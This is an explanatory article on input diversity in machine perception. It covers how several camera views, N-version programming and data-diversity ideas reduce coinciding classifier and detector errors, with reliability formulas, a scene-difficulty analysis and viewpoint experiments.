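# Input diversity in machine perception: using several views to keep one model's errors from coinciding

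## What input diversity is and where the idea comes from

Input diversity is a way to make a machine-learning system more reliable by giving it two or more different inputs that show the same scene. For example, a car approaching a red traffic light might have two cameras that view the light from different angles. Both images go to the same classifier, the software that identifies the light's colour. If the classifier gets the first image wrong, perhaps because of glare, it may still get the second right because the angle and lighting are slightly different. Fumio Machida, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used two cameras and a red light to illustrate the idea in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019).

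Each such input is a view of the scene. How much a second view helps depends mostly on the repeat-error rate, the chance that the model errs on the second view given that it erred on the first. If the glare reaches both cameras, the second image may be as misleading as the first.

### Classifiers, detectors and their errors

A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as red, amber or green. Its error rate is the share of images it labels wrongly.

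A detector has a harder task. It takes an image of a whole street and returns a list of objects, each with a class (car, pedestrian, bicycle) and a rectangle, called the bounding box, marking its position in the image. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) sort detector errors into omissions, false detections and misclassifications. An omission is a missed object, such as a pedestrian in the road for whom the detector returns no box. A false detection is a box around an object that isn't there, such as a shadow reported as a car. A misclassification puts the wrong class on a real object. These errors also differ in their consequences. A missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, while a false detection may only make the car brake unnecessarily, though that has its own dangers on a motorway.

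A detector's answer can also be partly right, which affects how we measure the benefit of a second view. Nagao and Machida describe an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog, and two sets of detections. Both sets include the person and miss the dog, but only the second includes the bicycle. If we score whole images, both sets are failures and the second view appears to add nothing. Scoring each object separately counts the bicycle as a gain, so for detectors it is more useful to ask whether both views fail on the same object. Detectors also have no exact equivalent of a classifier's accuracy, because nobody can sensibly count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing.

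### What a second run and a spare camera are good for

Running a classifier twice on the same image does not help against the model's own errors. A trained model in ordinary use performs a fixed calculation, so the second run repeats the first answer even when it is wrong. Machida makes this point about redundant copies of a model in general. A second run does help against some other faults, such as transient memory errors. Machida (2025), in a talk on reliable machine-learning systems, lists these as a threat separate from mispredictions. A bit of memory that flips during one run will probably not flip in the same way during the next.

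A spare camera also serves a different purpose from a second view. The spare takes over if the first camera breaks, for example when a cable comes loose or a sensor fails. The two cameras should be as alike as possible, ideally pointing the same way and delivering the same picture, so that the rest of the system can carry on as before. But identical pictures give almost no protection against misrecognition, because the classifier will misread both for the same reason. A second view therefore has to differ from the first. It also has to be in use all the time, because a misread traffic light, unlike a broken camera, produces no obvious fault that could trigger a switch to the other view.

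The same distinction separates two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it "does not address the nominal performance" of those systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the function is still inadequate, such as when a red light is misread through two working cameras. One pair of cameras can help with both kinds of hazard, but testing whether the car survives the loss of a camera doesn't measure how often both images mislead the classifier.

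### N-version programming

Designers of conventional computer systems had already faced the problem of copies that make the same mistakes. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea of checking one computation against a dissimilar one to the nineteenth century and Dionysius Lardner's analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. In the early electronic era, though, redundancy meant identical copies. The mathematician John von Neumann envisaged three identical units with a majority vote, which works well when one unit breaks. According to *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025), engineers had realised by the late 1970s that identical copies may contain identical design faults. All three units can then produce the same wrong result, which a majority vote cannot detect.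 Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen defined N-version programming in 1977 as the independent production of two or more "functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification". Separate teams write the programs, preferably with different languages and tools, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The programs run in parallel on the same input, and a voting component selects the majority result if there is one. A related scheme from the same decade, the recovery block, runs one program at a time and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the system returns to its earlier state and tries a differently written alternative.

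Aircraft makers adopted the principle. According to Powell and colleagues, each flight control computer in the Airbus A320 has two lanes that run differently designed programs. Both lanes receive the same inputs, and each checks the other's results. If the results diverge, the computer isolates its own output and another computer takes over.

Writing the same program several times is expensive, and separately written programs turned out to be less different than people had hoped. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from a single specification, then ran each program on a million randomly generated inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent. The experiment was controversial,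 and Powell and colleagues point to a later reanalysis of the same results in which the N-version systems were still substantially more reliable than a single program. Both findings can be true, because redundant parts can fail together more often than independent parts would and still fail together far less often than a single part fails. The same holds for two views of a traffic light.

(The expense, at least, has shrunk. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program.)

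### Data diversity: one program, several inputs

All of these schemes vary the program and hold the input fixed. Ammann and Knight proposed the reverse in *Data Diversity* (1986) and published a journal version under the same title in 1988. They observed that faulty programs often fail only in special cases, and that many programs can receive logically the same input in many different forms. So if a program fails on one form of the input, a slightly different form may not trigger the fault.

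Producing the alternative forms is called re-expression. The simplest method is to change a measured number slightly. Sensors are imprecise, so a program that controls a machine should give an acceptable answer for any value within the sensor's tolerance. Other methods preserve all the information, such as rotating a set of points or moving the origin when only the points' relative positions matter to the program. Ammann and Knight's pilot study used some of the faulty programs from the 27-program experiment. These programs processed radar tracks, and Ammann and Knight moved each radar point to a random place on a small circle around its original position.

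Every possible input can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input, so fifteen radar points with two coordinates each give thirty dimensions. A fault makes the program fail throughout some part of that space, which Ammann and Knight call a failure region. Re-expression moves the input to a nearby point, and the program succeeds if that point lies outside the region. The regions they plotted were solid, with no correct answers inside, and varied greatly in size. A shift that easily clears one region may therefore be far too small for another, and the shift can only be made larger if the new input still means the same thing.

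They described two ways of building a system on this principle:

- **Retry block.** The program runs once and an acceptance test checks the result. If the result fails the test, the system re-expresses the input and runs the same program again, until a result passes or time runs out. This is the recovery block with new inputs in place of new programs.
- **N-copy programming.** Several copies of the program run in parallel, each on a slightly different form of the input, and a voter compares the results. This is the counterpart of N-version programming.

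The retry block is difficult to use in a camera system because it needs an acceptance test. A plausibility check might reject a traffic light that changes colour five times in a second, but a test that could reliably tell whether "red" was the right answer would have to be a better traffic-light classifier than the model it was checking. The N-copy arrangement avoids this problem because it only needs to compare answers. However, correct answers may not match exactly, since changed inputs can lead to slightly different correct outputs. For example, two cameras will place the same pedestrian at different positions in their images, so software has to work out which boxes belong together before it can compare them.

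The comparison is useful even when it doesn't show which answer is right. Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991), in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, studied data diversity only as a way to detect errors. If two forms of an input should give the same output and the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. More recently, Di Giandomenico and colleagues have generalised the method to input changes that should change the output in a known way. For example, mirroring a picture of a left-turn arrow should change the answer to "right turn", so the two answers can be checked against each other.

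### Model diversity and input diversity

In his 2019 proposal, Machida brought these two traditions to machine learning and named the two kinds of variation. Model diversity comes from using different models, which engineers can obtain by varying the learning algorithm, its settings or the training data. Input diversity comes from giving a model different samples of the same thing.

The analogy with ordinary software is close but imperfect. A programmer writes a program to a specification, whereas a model is trained on examples, and its errors come mainly from the algorithm and the data. Models are also very sensitive to their inputs. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, cites a case in which changing a single pixel in a picture of a red traffic light led a model to classify it as green with more than 90% confidence. This sensitivity is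 a weakness, but Machida infers from it that a tiny change can also correct a wrong answer. Input diversity relies on such corrections, though changing the input can also introduce errors.

With two processing modules, the distinction yields three designs. Machida's abbreviations for them recur throughout the later literature.

| Design | Abbreviation | At the red light | Both modules err when |
|---|---|---|---|
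| Two models, one input | DMSI (double model, single input) | One camera's image goes to two different classifiers | The one image defeats both classifiers |
| One model, two inputs | SMDI (single model, double input) | Two cameras' images go to two copies of one classifier | Both images defeat the one classifier |
| Two models, two inputs | DMDI (double model, double input) | Each camera's image goes to a different classifier | Each image defeats the classifier that receives it |

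The A320's two lanes are effectively a DMSI design, and N-copy programming with two copies is SMDI. With two particular models and two particular cameras, an engineer can build each design in two ways, giving six possible systems. The third design, which varies both the model and the input, is not necessarily the best. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page by Machida's research group, calls the choice "not entirely trivial" and says it depends on how the errors of the models and inputs correlate.

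In his 2019 analysis, Machida counts a two-module system as failing only when both modules are wrong. That is generous, because when one module reports red and the other green, something still has to decide what the car does. In the 2025 talk, he uses a stricter system that gives an answer only if the two modules agree.

Using one model with two inputs is attractive largely for practical reasons. Building and maintaining several good models is expensive, and a developer may have only one worth using. The developer can also add a second input after the model is in service. The drawback is that both modules share the gaps in what the model learned. If the training data contained no traffic lights of a certain design, a second camera angle may not help at all.

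### Where the different inputs come from

Separate cameras are the most direct source of input diversity. Because they are in different places, one may see a traffic light that a lorry hides from the other. No transformation of the blocked camera's image could reveal that light. This approach requires extra hardware, and the cameras' fields of view must overlap.

A single camera can supply different inputs at different moments. According to Knight, researchers working on two-version systems in conventional software proposed a similar idea, "temporal separation", in the early 1980s. The two programs would take their data from adjacent time frames so that they would be less likely to fail at the same time. On a moving car, successive video frames show a traffic light from slightly different distances, though frames taken a fraction of a second apart may be almost identical.

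Using altered copies of one image is the form of input diversity closest to Ammann and Knight's re-expression. Software adds a little noise to the picture, rotates it slightly or shifts it by a few pixels, then passes the result to the same model. This requires only an extra processing step before the model and the computing time for another run, with no new camera and no waiting. But an altered copy adds no information about the scene, so a lorry that hides the light in the original also hides it in every copy.

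## How to calculate the chance that two views fail together

Let f be the model's error rate on the first view, and let β be its repeat-error rate, the probability that it errs on the second view given that it erred on the first. The joint failure rate, the probability that it errs on both views, is βf. For example, if a classifier misreads 2% of traffic lights through one camera, and misreads 30% of those same lights through a second, it misreads 0.6% of all lights through both.

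If the two views' errors are independent, β equals the second view's error rate, and the joint failure rate is the product of the two error rates. For two cameras at 2% each, that would be 0.04%, one-fifteenth of the 0.6% above. If the second image is an exact copy of the first, β is 1 and the second view adds nothing. Most pairs probably fall somewhere between, so f alone is a poor guide to how well a pair will do.

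### Two models, two inputs, or both

Machida also uses a quantity α, which describes two models in the same way that β describes two inputs. α is the number of inputs on which both models err, divided by the number on which the better model errs. It ranges from 0, when the models never err on the same input, to 1, when the other model errs on every input that the better model gets wrong. Two models that receive the same input therefore both fail with probability αf₁, where f₁ is the better model's error rate.

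The design with two models and two inputs takes more work. Suppose the first model, again the better one, has erred on the first input. The second model can then fail on the second input in two ways:

- With probability β, the second input would have defeated the first model too. A share α of the inputs that defeat the first model also defeat the second.
- With probability 1 − β, the first model would have handled the second input correctly. The second model may still fail on it. Inputs that defeat only the second model make up f₂ − αf₁ of the total, and inputs that the first model handles make up 1 − f₁, so the chance is (f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁).

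Adding the two cases and multiplying by f₁ gives the joint failure rate:

f₁ × [βα + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)]

Machida's example uses an error rate of 0.2 for both models, which is far too high for a car but keeps the arithmetic simple. With β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the four designs compare as follows.

| Design | Failure rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one input | f | 0.20 |
| Two models, one input (DMSI) | αf | 0.10 |
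| One model, two inputs (SMDI) | βf | 0.08 |
| Two models, two inputs (DMDI) | the expression above | 0.055 |

The 2019 paper ends its derivation with a shorter formula, f₁ × [(β − f₁)α + f₂], which gives 0.060 instead of the last figure above. This formula does not follow from the longer one, which correctly simplifies to f₁ × [(β − f₁)α + (1 − β)f₂]/(1 − f₁). The error is easy to miss because the two versions agree when β = f₁, the only case the paper mentions as a check. When β = 1, the second input is no better than the first, so the chance of failing together should be the same as for two models on one input, which is 0.10. The longer formula gives 0.10, while the shorter one gives 0.12.

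The ranking of the designs can change with the numbers. If the two models have equal error rates and β is larger than f, varying both the model and the input fails less often than varying the input alone, unless the models err on exactly the same inputs. It fails more often than two models on one input only when α is smaller than f, that is, when the models fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. When α = 0, two models on one input never fail together, but the combined design still fails 3% of the time because each model can receive an input it gets wrong.

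Machida extended the analysis in a 2023 journal paper, *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of Two-version Machine Learning Systems*. According to the University of Tsukuba's summary of the paper, *Theoretical Model for Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Systems*, the combined design is the most stable way to improve reliability under generally assumed conditions.

### The later, conditional definitions

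Machida (2025) restates the definitions from the 2023 paper, in which α and β are both conditional probabilities:

- α is the chance that model b errs on an input, given that model a errs on the same input.
- β is the chance that a model errs on input 2, given that the same model errs on input 1.

The wording of β has hardly changed, but the new version no longer assumes that the two inputs come from the same distribution. This matters because the second input is often worse than the first, for instance when it is a copy with added noise or comes from a badly placed camera. It also means that β depends on which input comes first. Suppose the model has an error rate of 2% on one camera and 10% on another, and gets both views wrong in 1.2% of scenes. Then β is 0.6 given an error on the good camera, but 0.12 given an error on the poor one. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without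 knowing which view came first.

The revision also removes an implicit assumption from the 2019 formula for the combined design, which uses the same α whether or not the first model has already failed on the first input. If the first model fails on both inputs, the scene is probably difficult, and the second model is more likely than usual to fail too. The 0.055 in the table is therefore probably too optimistic. The newer formula replaces the single α with two, one for each of the cases in the list above, and conditions both on the first model having already failed. This requires measuring one more quantity, and in the numerical example in the 2025 talk, Machida again assumes that the model and input effects are conditionally independent.

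### What happens when the views disagree

All these formulas count a disagreement as a success. Even for the stricter system in the 2025 talk, which answers only when its two parts agree, reliability is the probability that the system does not output an error. A system that gives no output therefore counts as reliable, even though the car still has no reading of the light's colour.

In the example with f = 0.2 and β = 0.4, one camera gives the right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With two cameras, both are right 68% of the time, both are wrong 8% of the time, and one is right and the other wrong in the remaining 24%. The second camera reduces wrong outputs from 20% to 8%, but it also reduces right ones from 80% to 68%.

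The same question came up in the dispute over N-version programming. In their 27-program experiment, Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if the wrong results differed and the system produced no wrong output. One critic objected to this. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that if producing no result were satisfactory, one could make any program "arbitrarily reliable by making it abort on every execution".

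Whether a machine can safely give no output when its views disagree depends on what it can do next. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems with a good fallback. In the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnects if its two programs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, and the crew can still land the aircraft. On the Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. For systems like these, βf is close to the failure rate that matters for safety. A car in fast traffic has no equally safe fallback, so its designers also need the disagreement rate, which is 2f(1 − β) when both views have the same error rate.

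The formulas are too strict when two views are wrong in different ways. If the model reads a red light as amber in one view and green in the other, a system that requires the views to agree would give no output, but βf still counts the case as a failure.

### Scene difficulty

The product βf gives the joint failure rate once β has been measured, but it doesn't explain why β is high for one pair of views and low for another. Part of the explanation comes from work on conventional software. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked how often we should expect separately written programs to fail on the same input. For each input, they considered what proportion of all the programs people might write for the task would fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this proportion the difficulty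 of the input.

When one model processes several views of a scene, the scene takes the place of the input in the original theory, and a randomly chosen view takes the place of a randomly chosen program. The scene difficulty, θ, is the chance that the model errs on a randomly chosen view of the scene. A clean traffic light on a dull day might have a θ of 0.001, and one half covered by a branch might have a θ of 0.4. This exchange of roles is in the spirit of the original theory, since Littlewood and Miller (1989) show in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that the choice of input and the choice of program are mathematically dual.

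Suppose that, within any one scene, the errors on two views are independent. The chance that both views fail in that scene is then θ × θ. Averaging over all scenes gives the joint failure rate:

joint failure rate = mean of θ² = f² + variance of θ

The error rate f is the mean of θ, and the second step uses the standard rule that the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Dividing by f gives the repeat-error rate:

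β = f + (variance of θ)/f

β is larger than f whenever some scenes are harder than others, even though the errors are independent within each scene. An error on the first view suggests that the scene is hard, and the second view is more likely to fail in a hard scene. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

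The effect is small for the coins because the two conditions are similar. It is much larger when most cases are easy and a few are very hard, which is also more plausible for a camera system. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time, but the actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

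A low error rate does not show that programs fail independently, as Eckhardt and Lee point out. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on only two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, but if failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

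The formula for β also gives the right answer at the extremes. If every scene is equally hard, the variance is zero and β = f. If the model processes all views of a scene identically, θ is either 0 or 1 in every scene, so the variance is f(1 − f) and β = 1.

Independence within a scene is itself an assumption, and for two cameras a few centimetres apart it is a poor one. The same reflection may reach both of them while missing a camera on the other side of the car. The errors are then correlated even within the scene, and the true joint failure rate is higher than the mean of θ². (The physical reasons for this are the subject of the next section.)

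### Two unlike cameras

Two cameras of different types, or in very different positions, may find different scenes hard. Each then has its own difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, for the same scene. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, and their result carries over:

joint failure rate = f₁f₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both cameras, and negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both views fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose half of all scenes are bright and half are dark. With one camera, the model makes errors in 20% of bright scenes and 2% of dark ones, and with the other, 2% of bright scenes and 20% of dark ones. Each view has an error rate of 11%, so independent errors would coincide in 1.21%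 of scenes, but these errors coincide in only 0.4%.

It would be risky to count on negative correlation between failures. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real application, and they describe the one negative case in the experimental data they discuss as rather contrived. They also warn against choosing the second method only because it is different. If it is much less reliable than the first, a pair with one version from each method may fail more often than two versions made by the better method. The same applies to a second camera in an unusual but poor position.

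*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports measurements from a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Researchers switched individual faults on and off and divided the actual rate of joint failure for each pair of faults by the rate that independence predicts. The ratio would be 1 for independent faults, but the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative dependence. Dependence was strongly negative when one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, because one of the two programs was then always right. Two views would behave this way if one misread only red lights and the other misread only green ones.

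Some of the positive dependence had a less obvious cause, which Bishop calls error masking. The programs combined several conditions with a logical OR, so a wrong value for one condition had no effect as long as another was true. Errors showed only when all the other conditions were false, which happened in both programs at once because they received the same inputs. Camera systems can have the same problem. If a system checks only whether anybody is in the road, missing one person in a crowd doesn't change the answer, but missing a lone pedestrian does, and that pedestrian is alone in both views. Even if the views' errors are independent for each person, the errors in their final answers can therefore still be correlated.

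### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Six of the 27 student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed in a million tests, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same test if they failed independently. Their figures imply about 126 such tests. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed on each of two of those tests. The statistic for testing independence was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

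Their counts also give an estimate of β for two programs picked at random, about 0.018. A program was thus around 26 times more likely to fail on a test that another program had failed than on an ordinary test. But a random pair still failed together only about once for every 54 failures of a single program. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three with a majority vote, compared with 0.0007 for one program.

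Two programs can have very different failure rates even when their failures are strongly dependent, as one of the shared mistakes shows. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and some programmers forgot one of the two possible arrangements. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every time the second did, so for this mistake β is 1 as a share of the second program's failures and 0.16 (37/231) as a share of the first's.

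Knight and Leveson say that their experiment's result may not extend to other programs, and Bishop thinks that the task may be close to a worst case because its specification contains so many OR conditions. However, a later NASA study of 20 programs for a different task also rejected independence. Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. Two camera views can likewise fail in the same scene for different reasons, such as glare in one and an obstruction in the other, and the joint failure rate includes these cases.

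### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of scenes are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Errors are independent within each scene.

The error rate on one view is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The joint failure rate of two views is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0251. If the views failed independently, the joint rate would be 0.059², or about 0.0035, so they fail together about seven times as often as they would if independent. Dividing the joint rate by the single-view rate gives β ≈ 0.43.

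β is this high because the hard scenes produce most of the errors. Although only one scene in ten is hard, 85% of the errors on the first view come from hard scenes. After a first error, the second view is therefore usually facing a scene in which it has an even chance of failing. The easy scenes contribute almost nothing to the joint failures.

A third view allows a majority vote, but in this example the vote is hardly better than a single view. In an easy scene, two of three views fail together only about three times in 10,000. In a hard scene, each view is as good as a coin toss, and so is the majority of three. The vote fails in 0.050 of all cases, compared with 0.059 for one view and 0.010 for three views with independent errors. More views would not help, since half of the hard scenes will always go wrong. (If θ were above 0.5 in the hard scenes, voting would make them worse.)

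The result depends on the mix of scenes as well as on the cameras. If only 1% of scenes were hard, β would fall to 0.17. If the test set contained no hard scenes, f and β would both be 0.01, and the engineers would conclude that the errors were independent. Machida (2019), in slides on the diversity of models, makes the related point that accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of a system's reliability in use.

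### The effective number of views

The correlation between the errors on two views, ρ, also describes the dependence. Under the same assumption of independence within each scene, ρ is the variance of θ divided by f(1 − f). In the worked example, that is 0.0216/0.0555, or 0.39.

The correlation shows how much an average over several views can reduce random variation. With n independent views, the variance of the average is that of a single view divided by n. Correlation makes it larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the effective number of independent views is:

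n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five views and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of views is 5/2.56, or about 2, so the five average out noise about as well as two independent views would. Adding more views helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

The effective number applies to averages and may give wrong answers if it replaces n in other calculations. It depends only on the correlation between pairs of views, but the result of a vote depends on the whole distribution of θ. Two systems with the same f and ρ can therefore get different results from a vote once they have three or more views.

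### Coverage and certainty

Two further measures set limits on how well a system can do when it chooses between conflicting answers. Coverage of errors is the share of cases in which at least one view gives the right answer. Certainty of accurate prediction is the share in which every view does. For two views with the same error rate, coverage is 1 − βf and certainty is 1 − 2f + βf. The difference between them is the disagreement rate. The joint failure rate does not show how a system should choose when the views disagree.

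Nagao and Machida show that the reliability of any voting rule lies between certainty, the chance that every view is right, and coverage, the chance that at least one view is right. The rule can only pick from the views' answers, so it must be right when they are all right and wrong when they are all wrong. Its reliability within these limits depends on how well it handles cases where only some views are right. In the worked example, the limits move apart as the number of views grows.

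| Views | Certainty | Majority vote correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 0.907 | – | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.886 | 0.950 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.950 | 0.997 |

With five views, at least one is right 99.7% of the time, but a majority vote is right only 95% of the time. Adding a view never lowers coverage, the share of cases in which at least one view is right. Even a sixth camera that gave random answers would raise it. When coverage is high, the right answer is usually among the views' answers, but the system still has to identify it.

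A weaker network can still increase coverage. In the 2019 slides, Machida gives results for three neural networks on 2,520 test samples. The best network alone made 130 errors, for a coverage of 0.948. Adding the second-best raised coverage to 0.962, and adding the third, which made 247 errors by itself, raised it to 0.975.

The limits depend on the rule picking one of the answers on offer and on only a right answer counting as a success. A rule that averages the answers can do better than coverage suggests. If one detector box lies too far left of a pedestrian and another too far right, both may count as wrong while their average is right. If giving no output also counts as a success, a system can beat the upper limit by discarding two wrong answers that disagree.

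For detectors, Nagao and Machida calculate coverage and certainty object by object. For each image, they list all the real objects and all the false detections from any view. Coverage is 1 minus the share of the list that every view got wrong, averaged over all images. Certainty is 1 minus the share that at least one view got wrong, averaged the same way. For their image with a person, a bicycle and a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. A false detection that appears in only one view counts as covered, since the other view correctly has no box there.

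## Why a change of viewpoint changes the answer, and which errors survive it

A second view is useful only if it differs from the first, but two cameras on the same car often produce nearly identical images of a distant object because they see it from almost the same direction.

### The angle between two views

If two cameras are a distance b apart (the baseline) and an object is straight ahead at distance d, the angle between their lines of sight to it is 2 arctan(b/2d), or about 57.3 × b/d degrees for all but the nearest objects. For an object 30 m away, the angle is 0.6° when the cameras are 0.3 m apart and 2.3° when they are 1.2 m apart.

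| Distance to the object | Cameras 0.3 m apart | Cameras 1.2 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.4° | 13.7° |
| 10 m | 1.7° | 6.9° |
| 30 m | 0.6° | 2.3° |
| 100 m | 0.2° | 0.7° |

The views from a car's cameras differ most when the object is close, which is when the car has the least time to react. At 100 km/h, a car covers 30 m in about 1.1 seconds and 10 m in less than 0.4 seconds. Moving the cameras further apart helps only a little. Even if they are 2 m apart, about the full width of a car, their viewing angles to an object 30 m away differ by just 3.8°. A camera on a roadside pole may see the same object from the side, up to 90° away from the car's view.

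### What differs between the two images

An obstruction can make the largest difference. Suppose two cameras are 1.2 m apart, with a lorry 15 m ahead and a traffic light 30 m ahead. Their lines of sight meet at the light, so they are 0.6 m apart where they pass the lorry. If the lorry's edge falls within that gap, one camera sees the light and the other doesn't. Otherwise, the lorry hides the light from both cameras or from neither. With cameras 0.3 m apart, the gap is only 0.15 m, but that is still enough to see past a thin post. If the second camera is the one whose view is blocked, it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

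Each camera also sees the object in a slightly different pose. Models learn from photographs, and people photograph most objects from a few usual sides, so a change of viewpoint can bring a familiar side into view or take it away. The effect is strongest when a camera looks exactly along a thin or flat object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls this an accidental viewpoint. In one of its examples, a model described a chest of drawers as a book. A second camera on the same car may be little help, because if a road sign 0.6 m wide is edge-on to one camera, a camera 2.3° away sees a strip of its face only 2.4 cm wide.

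The background can change more than the object does. The two cameras' lines of sight cross at the object and spread apart behind it. If the cameras are 1.2 m apart and a pedestrian is 30 m away, the lines are 1.2 m apart at a wall 60 m away and almost 11 m apart at a hillside 300 m away. One camera may therefore see a dark coat against a dark hedge while the other sees it against a pale gate. A model may also infer what an object is from its surroundings. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, found this tendency among 21 vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A new background can therefore remove a misleading clue or introduce one.

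Two side-by-side cameras with the same lens show a distant object at almost the same size in pixels. The size differs if one camera sits further forward or has a longer lens. A lens with three times the focal length makes the object three times as wide and tall in the image, which may be enough to correct an error caused by too little detail. The longer lens also has a narrower field of view, so it may cut off part of a nearby lorry and make the lorry harder to recognise.

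A second camera helps mainly with glare from reflections. When the sun shines straight into the cameras, its light reaches both from the same direction because it is so far away. But the sun's reflection in a flat window moves as far as the camera does, so cameras 1.2 m apart see the bright spot in places 1.2 m apart. It may cover a brake light in one image and miss it in the other. On a curved surface, the spot usually moves less.

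Dirt or a water drop on one camera's lens can blur a pedestrian in that camera's image and leave the other camera's image sharp. But cameras on the same car often get dirty at the same time, for instance when a lorry throws up spray.

Any of these differences can correct an error or introduce one. If both views have the same error rate, the second corrects the first's errors exactly as often as it introduces new ones, each in a share f(1 − β) of cases. Replacing one camera with the other therefore does not lower the error rate, and the benefit has to come from comparing or combining their answers.

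### Early experiments on viewpoint

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on computer renderings of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. From 36 ordinary upright views of each object, it gave the right label 83% of the time. When they turned and moved the objects at random, its accuracy on the median object was 3.09%. Many of these random poses, such as a school bus lying on its roof, are rare on roads, so 3.09% is not an estimate of accuracy in traffic.

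Another part of the experiment is closer to the case of two cameras. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses in which the classifier recognised it, then varied one property of the pose at a time, trying 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a rotation of 8° to 10°, a sideways shift of two pixels or a 5.4% change in the object's area in the image. Mounting a camera 1.2 m further forward would change the image area of an object 30 m away by about 8.5%.

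The rotation figure could be too high or too low. The random angles covered a full turn and were on average 3.6° apart, so the test could easily miss errors caused by smaller rotations. The starting poses came from the random sample, where correctly classified poses were rare and often close to misclassified ones, so the model may still recognize an upright bus after a larger turn.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) used real photographs instead. They asked thousands of online workers to photograph household objects at home, with the rotation, camera angle and room chosen at random, and kept 50,000 pictures. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these than on the same kinds of object in ImageNet, the standard photograph collection they were trained on. People named about 95% of the objects correctly. For one network, the gap between the best and worst conditions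 was about 20 points for rotation and 15 points each for camera angle and room. Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object, so chance probably accounts for part of these gaps.

Neither experiment shows how far a camera must move to escape a bad viewpoint. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence, because it searched for whole regions of bad viewpoints. It used 100 digital objects and only views in which people could still recognise them. The classifier ResNet-50 was wrong on about 19% of ordinary views, 54% of views from random camera positions and 89% of views from the bad regions. None of the 40 classifiers tested on views from these regions reached 50% accuracy.

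These regions are the counterpart of Ammann and Knight's failure regions in conventional programs, and some were wide. The horizontal direction of the views behind the 89% figure had a standard deviation of about 22°, so cameras 2.3° apart would usually both be inside such a region. Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from around the worst viewpoint they had found for each. The classifier was wrong in at least 95% of the video frames for six objects, in 81% for a seventh, and in none for the eighth, an orange. But their method favoured wide regions, so everyday errors may come from narrower ones.

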